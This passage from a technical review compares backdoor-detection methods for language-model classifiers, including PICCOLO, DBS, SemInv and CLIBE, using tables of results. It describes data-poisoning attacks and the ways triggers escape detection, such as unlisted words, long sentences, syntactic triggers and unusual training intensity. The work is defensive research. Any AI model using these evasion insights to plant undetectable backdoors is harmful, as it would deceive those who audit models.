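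In the first table, CSO recovered 94% of the tokens, UAT 18%, PICCOLO 7%, DBS 5% and GBDA 2%. Searching over words brought no clear benefit, since PICCOLO, which does so, did slightly better than DBS and GBDA but worse than UAT. The figures for the search by margin alone may contain a copying error, because the results for Qwen3-4B on both tasks and Flan-T5-small on topics match exactly for each kind of poisoning.

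These tests can't show whether searching over words helps when a trigger contains words that split into several tokens, because none of the triggers contain such words. "Tell me seriously" is three words and three tokens, so tying word pieces together would not help a token search.

PICCOLO's settings also differed from the original. Li and colleagues describe it as a search over embeddings, and they reduced its trigger length from seven to three. Seven is the number of token slots PICCOLO uses for each word, so if that is the setting they changed, the search could no longer represent words longer than three tokens. They also scored PICCOLO on how much of the trigger it recovered, although Liu and colleagues say it isn't meant to recover a trigger exactly.

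### Detection on the same language models

PICCOLO did much better at detecting the backdoors than at recovering their triggers. This table adds up the results of Li and colleagues for both triggers and all four language models, again at the higher poisoning rate:

| Detector | Reviews: backdoored models found (of 160) | Reviews: clean models flagged (of 40) | Topics: backdoored models found (of 160) | Topics: clean models flagged (of 40) |
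|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO | 152 | 3 | 153 | 2 |
| PICCOLO | 120 | 6 | 35 | 2 |
| DBS | 74 | 29 | 44 | 25 |

On film reviews, PICCOLO found three-quarters of the backdoored models, and all six of its false alarms were on Flan-T5-large. It found all 20 of the Qwen3-0.6B models with the trigger "mb". It could not have recovered that string, so it must have relied on surrogates. On the seven topics, it missed most of the backdoors.

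PICCOLO did better than DBS here, the reverse of round 6. On film reviews, DBS found fewer backdoored models than PICCOLO and flagged most of the clean ones. Its threshold may be part of the reason, because Li and colleagues report changing only the number of iterations, and a loss value that separates clean from backdoored models in TrojAI may not do so for a large language model.

CSO, the best detector in these tests, also searches over tokens. The best detector in round 6 didn't search over words either. CSO was much slower than the others, though. On Qwen3-0.6B, it took more than 23 hours per model, compared with 75 minutes for UAT, 60 for PICCOLO and 20 for GBDA.

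### How much of the difference comes from the unit

The ablation is evidence that the choice between searching over words and searching over tokens changes detection accuracy by about 9 percentage points. It tested only one detector on one set of sentiment classifiers, whose triggers are fixed strings that often contain rare words split into several tokens. The effect might be smaller for models with shorter or more common trigger words, and the tests with "Tell me seriously" give no reason to expect any effect when every trigger word is a single token.

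The effect still combines two changes, keeping the pieces of a word together and shortening the list of candidates. The GPT results suggest that the shorter list matters, since the entire benefit there came from fewer false alarms. But an attacker can choose a word that isn't on the shorter list, and this ablation barely measures that risk.

It is unclear how much the word encoding would add to a better search such as DBS, because nobody has published a version of DBS that searches over words. DBS made about 22 errors on the 480 round 6 test models, so any change could raise its accuracy there by at most 4.6 points, about half of what PICCOLO gained. Some of those errors may be unrelated to split words.

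No figure isolates the effect of searching over words rather than tokens on recovering the trigger itself. Two results favour words. PICCOLO achieved better ranks than GBDA, and on model 231 only the word-level search brought out "im", "men" and "sity" together. Measuring the effect would require repeating the ablation with the same optimiser and list of allowed words, and recording where the trigger's pieces rank in each version.

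## Triggers that one or both searches cannot reach

A word search can return only the words on its list, and a token search with ten positions can return at most ten tokens. An attacker can choose a word that isn't on the list or a trigger longer than ten tokens. Some attacks don't use a fixed string, so neither search has an exact trigger to recover.

### Words outside the dictionary

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on triggers that its list of 7,000 words doesn't contain. They built larger dictionaries of 14,000 and 21,000 words and planted backdoors in 160 models. Half of these models had triggers made of words that only the two larger dictionaries contain, and the other half had triggers made of words that only the largest contains. Single words and phrases were equally common. PICCOLO detected these shares of the backdoored models:

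| Dictionary used by PICCOLO | Trigger words first included at 14,000 | Trigger words first included at 21,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 words | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 14,000 words | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 21,000 words | 0.85 | 0.87 |

A larger dictionary helped only if it contained the trigger. Going from 7,000 to 14,000 words made no real difference for triggers that only the largest dictionary contains.

PICCOLO detected more than half of the backdoors even when the trigger words were not on its list. It flagged only 5% of clean DistilBERT models in TrojAI's round 6, so false alarms can't explain these detections. It must have relied on substitutes for the trigger words, perhaps listed words that share a piece or a meaning with the trigger.

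Liu and colleagues point out that PICCOLO can also search over tokens, which needs no dictionary. In round 6, the token search found 87 of 120 backdoored DistilBERT models, or 73%. This suggests that it would do better than the word search on unlisted words, although the two tests used different models. But a tester doesn't know whether the trigger is on the list, so the safe choice is to run both searches, which can raise more false alarms. On the 120 clean DistilBERT models in round 6, the word search raised 6 false alarms and the token search 15, so running both would flag between 15 and 21 clean models.

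No dictionary can cover every possible trigger, because an attacker can invent a string. One such trigger, "mb", kept Li and colleagues from testing PICCOLO. A token search can easily reach a string this short.

### How much memory a larger dictionary takes

Liu and colleagues stopped at 21,000 words because their graphics card ran out of memory. The likely cause is the word-to-token table, which has seven slots for each word and 30,522 numbers in each slot. If the software stores every zero as a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes, the table for 7,000 words takes

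7,000 × 7 × 30,522 × 4 ≈ 6.0 billion bytes

or about 6 GB. The size grows in proportion to the dictionary, so 21,000 words take about 18 GB.

Almost all of this space holds zeros. Both the word-to-token table and the embedding table stay fixed during the search, so a tester could multiply them once in advance. The result has 768 numbers per slot instead of 30,522, and the search gives the same answer:

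| Words | Word-to-token table, all zeros stored | Tables multiplied in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 6 GB | 0.15 GB |
| 14,000 | 12 GB | 0.30 GB |
| 21,000 | 18 GB | 0.45 GB |
| 100,000 | 85 GB | 2.2 GB |

These estimates cover only the tables, and the search also needs memory for the model and its gradients, but memory shouldn't rule out a much larger dictionary. A more serious problem is that each added word is another candidate that might change a clean model's predictions. Rare words may also split into more than seven tokens, and then every word in the table would need more slots.

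### Whether round 6 favoured the word search

PICCOLO's word list comes from a 2005 paper by Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann on recognising positive and negative phrases. If TrojAI's organisers drew the round 6 triggers from the same list, PICCOLO had an advantage in that round that it wouldn't have against a real attacker. NIST's catalogue entry for the round 6 test set mentions "a known trigger" but no word list, so a shared source is unconfirmed.

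The results suggest a large overlap between PICCOLO's list and the organisers' trigger words. Liu and colleagues give a rank in the list for at least one trigger word in each of the 24 backdoored training models, so the list contained at least part of each trigger. If the organisers had picked words at random from a dictionary of 100,000, a given word would have had only a 7% chance of being on the list. The list also contains the uncommon word "immensity".

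PICCOLO's word search found 88% of the backdoored DistilBERT models in the round 6 test set, close to the 83% to 87% it reached in the tests above when its dictionary contained the trigger. Its detection rate was 30 points lower when the dictionary did not contain the trigger. The advantage of searching over words rather than tokens in round 6 may therefore depend on a dictionary that happens to contain the triggers.

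### Long triggers

PICCOLO's true positive rate falls as triggers get longer. In round 5, it was 0.96 for characters and 0.68 for phrases, and in round 6 it was 0.93 for characters and 0.84 for phrases. On the round 7 training models, it was 1.00 for characters, 0.94 for single words and 0.84 for phrases. Where in the text a trigger works made less difference. In round 5, the rate was 0.78 for triggers that work only in the first half, 0.82 for those that work only in the second half and 0.84 for those that work anywhere.

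A single 31-word trigger sentence caused many of the misses in round 5. It begins "An Outside Context Problem was the sort of thing most civilisations encountered just once". Nineteen models had this trigger, and PICCOLO missed most of them. Without those 19 models, its rate for phrases and sentences would rise to between 0.70 and 0.74, still well below the rate in round 6.

The remaining gap could come from length or from meaning. Round 5's phrases make sense as English, while round 6's are random words. Liu and colleagues argue that a transformer represents a meaningful sentence in a more entangled way, so a search for individual words is unlikely to find it. They didn't compare meaningful and random triggers of the same length, so their results can't separate the two effects.

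A token search with a fixed number of positions can't return a sentence this long. Dynamic Bound-Scaling (DBS) has ten positions, fewer than a third of what the sentence needs. Xie and colleagues use only five in their detector, SemInv, and say five are enough because part of a long trigger often has a high attack success rate (ASR) by itself. That holds for many backdoors, but not for attacks like SOS, which train the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

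Even when PICCOLO recovers part of a trigger, it misses the backdoor if the recovered words pass neither the attack success rate (ASR) test nor the discriminativity analysis.

A backdoor is easier to detect when a model has several triggers, because the tester only needs to find one. Liu and colleagues trained models with two, four or eight triggers, each tied to a different part of the CLS embedding, to see whether this would hide the backdoor. PICCOLO still detected at least 88% of these models in every setting.

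### Triggers that leave words behind

In the Hidden Killer attack, the trigger is a sentence structure, and in the Combination Lock attack it is a pattern of synonyms. Neither has a fixed string, yet Liu and colleagues report that PICCOLO detected both. They tested it on 240 models for each attack, half of them clean. The models classified film reviews, offensive tweets or news:

| Attack | Backdoored models found (of 120) | Clean models flagged (of 120) | Detection accuracy |
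|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | 115 | 7 | 0.95 |
| Combination Lock | 113 | 13 | 0.92 |

DBS did about as well in the smaller tests by Shen and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data. The subordinate clauses that Hidden Killer puts at the front of sentences tend to start with the same few words. The phrase "when you" occurred 3 times in the clean film reviews and 120 times in the poisoned set, and "when he" rose from 0 to 67. In total, the twelve phrases they counted occurred 62 times in the clean set and 889 times in the poisoned one. A model trained on the poisoned set can learn that these phrases predict the target label, and a search can then recover them like any other trigger.

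Combination Lock leaves similar traces. PICCOLO recovered 17 words from eight backdoored models that flipped the label of every text in a set. The attack's paraphrases used these words, which were much more frequent in the poisoned data than in the clean data.

The searches therefore found words that the attack had made common, not the structure or the pattern of synonyms itself. They can do this only if the attack favours particular words and the model learns to rely on them.

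### Why later papers report failures

*CLIBE* argues that searches for fixed words have limited success against triggers of this kind. Xie and colleagues likewise say that earlier inversion methods struggle with triggers that preserve a sentence's meaning. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of attacks:

| Attack | Liu and colleagues; Shen and colleagues | *CLIBE* | Xie and colleagues |
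|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | yes | yes | yes |
| Synonyms (Combination Lock) | yes | no | yes |
| Writing style | no | yes | no |
| Machine-written continuation | no | yes | no |

A word search has less to find in the last two attacks. In a style attack, a language model rewrites the text in a particular manner. One example in *CLIBE* turns a complaint about a vet's bill into "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles". In the last attack, a language model continues the original text, and the backdoor responds to how predictable machine-written text is. The continuations differ in content, so they may share no word.

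Hidden Killer appears in all three columns, so the choice of attacks can't explain the disagreement about it. According to *CLIBE*, the result depends heavily on which clean texts the tester uses. PICCOLO and DBS can find words that flip some sets of texts, but a random set has less than a 5% chance of giving an ASR of 0.8. The tester would need to know the trigger to choose a suitable set.

This is hard to reconcile with PICCOLO's 115 detections out of 120 if they came from the ASR test, which requires an ASR above 0.9. Many may have come from the discriminativity analysis, which doesn't need a high ASR, but Liu and colleagues don't give separate counts, so this is a guess. Poisoning strength may also have differed. A model trained on many poisoned texts containing "when you" is more likely to rely on that phrase.

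Detector settings may explain some of the difference from Xie and colleagues' results. They ran every earlier detector with the settings its developers had chosen for TrojAI, whereas Shen and colleagues had chosen DBS's loss threshold to suit each attack. Xie and colleagues also used long film reviews from IMDB, while those in Liu and colleagues' tests were mostly single sentences. An inserted phrase may have less influence on a long review. Except for the paper by Yan and colleagues, discussed below, each of these papers presents its own detector, so its comparisons are not neutral.

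### Preferring fluent triggers

SemInv, the detector of Xie and colleagues, searches over tokens with Gumbel-softmax, as GBDA does, and adds a penalty for text that a language model finds unlikely. For a text x with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, let

S(x) = −Σ log p(x_i | the tokens before x_i)

so S is low for fluent text. The search then minimises

L_inv(t, c) + 0.1 × (|S(x) − S(x ⊕ t)| + S(t))

where the first part of the penalty keeps the whole text about as fluent as before, and the second keeps the inserted string fluent.

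In one round 6 model with the trigger "tale", an ordinary search ranked "marven" higher because it had a lower loss. With the penalty, "tale" ranked first. The penalty helps when the attacker has chosen a natural trigger, but it makes it harder to find triggers made of random words, such as the phrase triggers in round 6.

If a string's loss is too high to count as proof of a backdoor, SemInv also measures how much the string's ASR changes when the tester moves it, shortens it or inserts it into texts with another label. Planted triggers often work only under certain conditions, so a large change suggests a backdoor. Xie and colleagues chose these conditions using 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT models.

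Xie and colleagues report that SemInv was more accurate than DBS on the round 6 test set, with a detection accuracy of 0.942. But Shen and colleagues had reported 0.954 for DBS on that set, so SemInv's lead depends on the newer run of DBS. PICCOLO recovered more of the planted triggers than DBS, which Xie and colleagues attribute to PICCOLO's search over words. But SemInv, which searches over tokens, recovered more than PICCOLO. All the detectors recovered only a limited share of the trigger words.

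On models backdoored with more advanced attacks, SemInv beat the other detectors in most cases. SOS was the most resistant attack. SemInv still inserts a fixed string of five tokens, so against Hidden Killer it can find words that accompany the trigger's sentence structure but can't rewrite a sentence into that structure.

### Searching the model's weights

The CLIBE detector avoids searching for text. It leaves the clean texts unchanged and slightly alters the model instead. For a candidate target label c and a few texts x that the model confidently assigns to another label, it looks for a change δ to the weights of the attention layers that lowers

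(1/k) Σ L(f(x; θ + δ), c)

where k is the number of texts. The idea is that a backdoor consists of neurons that stay inactive on normal texts. The trigger activates them, but a suitable change to the weights should do so as well, whatever form the trigger takes.

Since a change to the weights can make almost any model mislabel a few texts, CLIBE tests the altered model on other texts from the same class. If the model has a backdoor, the change should push nearly all of these texts towards the target label, because it has activated a mechanism that overrides their content, whereas in a clean model the effect should vary from text to text.

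CLIBE measures this evenness by taking the difference between the two labels' scores for each text and computing the entropy of these differences. If the differences are sorted into bins and p_i is the share in bin i, the entropy is −Σ p_i ln p_i. It is 0 if all the differences fall into one bin and 1.39 if they spread evenly over four. CLIBE flags the model if the entropy is below a threshold.

CLIBE averaged an F1 score above 0.90 and a ROC-AUC above 0.95 on the three attacks it was tested on. It also flagged one of 49 popular Hugging Face models as probably backdoored.

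CLIBE needs full access to the model and a general collection of texts, some of which must relate to the classifier's task. Texts written by ChatGPT also worked. CLIBE isn't mainly for fixed triggers, and it doesn't return a trigger string, so a tester still needs another way to find out what activates the backdoor.

### Letting a language model write the trigger

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to generate triggers. The defender has the poisoned training data and wants to repair a model trained on it, which is a very different task from scanning a downloaded model.

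The defender first identifies the target label from the training texts on which the classifier's confidence changes the most in early training. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then reads texts with that label and describes patterns that might be the trigger. It rewrites texts from the other classes to include such a pattern and uses the classifier's losses as feedback to revise its instructions. Finally, the defender retrains the classifier on the rewritten texts with their correct labels.

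The search therefore runs over written instructions, which can describe a style or a structure as easily as a word. These are the average ASRs over three datasets:

| Trigger | ASR before repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 93% | 15% |
| Sentence | 100% | 5% |
| Style | 85% | 19% |
| Structure | 95% | 19% |

The average drop is 79 percentage points, slightly more than the 76.2% in the paper's summary. Accuracy on clean texts fell from 91.9% to 88.6% on average, but from 90.6% to 70.3% for the structure trigger on film reviews.

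The poisoned data gives this defender a large advantage. In one example, the language model identified the trigger "cf" in its first round by reading the target-label texts, which someone with only the finished classifier can't do. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their method with PICCOLO or DBS. They also tested only backdoored models, so the results don't show how often the method would report a trigger in a clean dataset.

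### Backdoors trained more or less strongly than usual

A fixed trigger can also be hard to find because of how the attacker trained the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) studied this by varying what they call training intensity, meaning how strongly the model learns from the poisoned texts.

The detectors were first run on 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's round 9, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO, which searches over words, correctly classified 96% of the clean models and 81% of the backdoored ones, compared with 83% and 69% for DBS, which searches over tokens. In the published results for round 6, the token search had done better.

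They then trained their own models on film reviews and hate speech, with a word, a sentence or a syntactic structure as the trigger. They tested these models with PICCOLO, DBS and a third detector, which classifies models by statistics of their weights, giving 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In 12 of them, the backdoors were harder to detect both when training was weaker than usual and when it was stronger. PICCOLO and DBS had different weaknesses, so a model that evades one may not evade the other.

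The study points to two causes. In some models, the planted trigger itself has a high loss, so a detector would reject it even if the search found it. Yan and colleagues measured a loss of about 5.0 at the trigger in one such model, compared with 0.6 in a model with ordinary training. That is surprisingly high for a working backdoor in a two-label classifier, because the loss is an average over texts, and a text that flips has a loss of at most 0.69. In other models, the loss is nearly flat over a wide area around the trigger, so the gradients don't lead the search towards it. Tying the pieces of a word together doesn't solve either problem.

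PICCOLO also detected almost none of the models backdoored through ordinary training on the film reviews, even though Liu and colleagues had reported 18 detections out of 20 for Hidden Killer with BERT on the same dataset. Part of the reason may be that Yan and colleagues stopped ordinary training once the trigger worked on 70% of texts, while PICCOLO's first test requires an ASR above 90%, so even an exact reconstruction of the trigger could fail. They also used a different architecture, RoBERTa, for which PICCOLO's other threshold may not have been suitable.

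These results cover one architecture, two datasets and three kinds of trigger, but they reveal a gap in the usual tests. TrojAI's organisers vary the triggers widely, with 197 phrases in round 9, but choose training settings from a typical range. Yan and colleagues suggest including models trained at other intensities when setting a detector's decision rule. This could correct a threshold that is too strict, but it wouldn't help a search that has no useful gradient.
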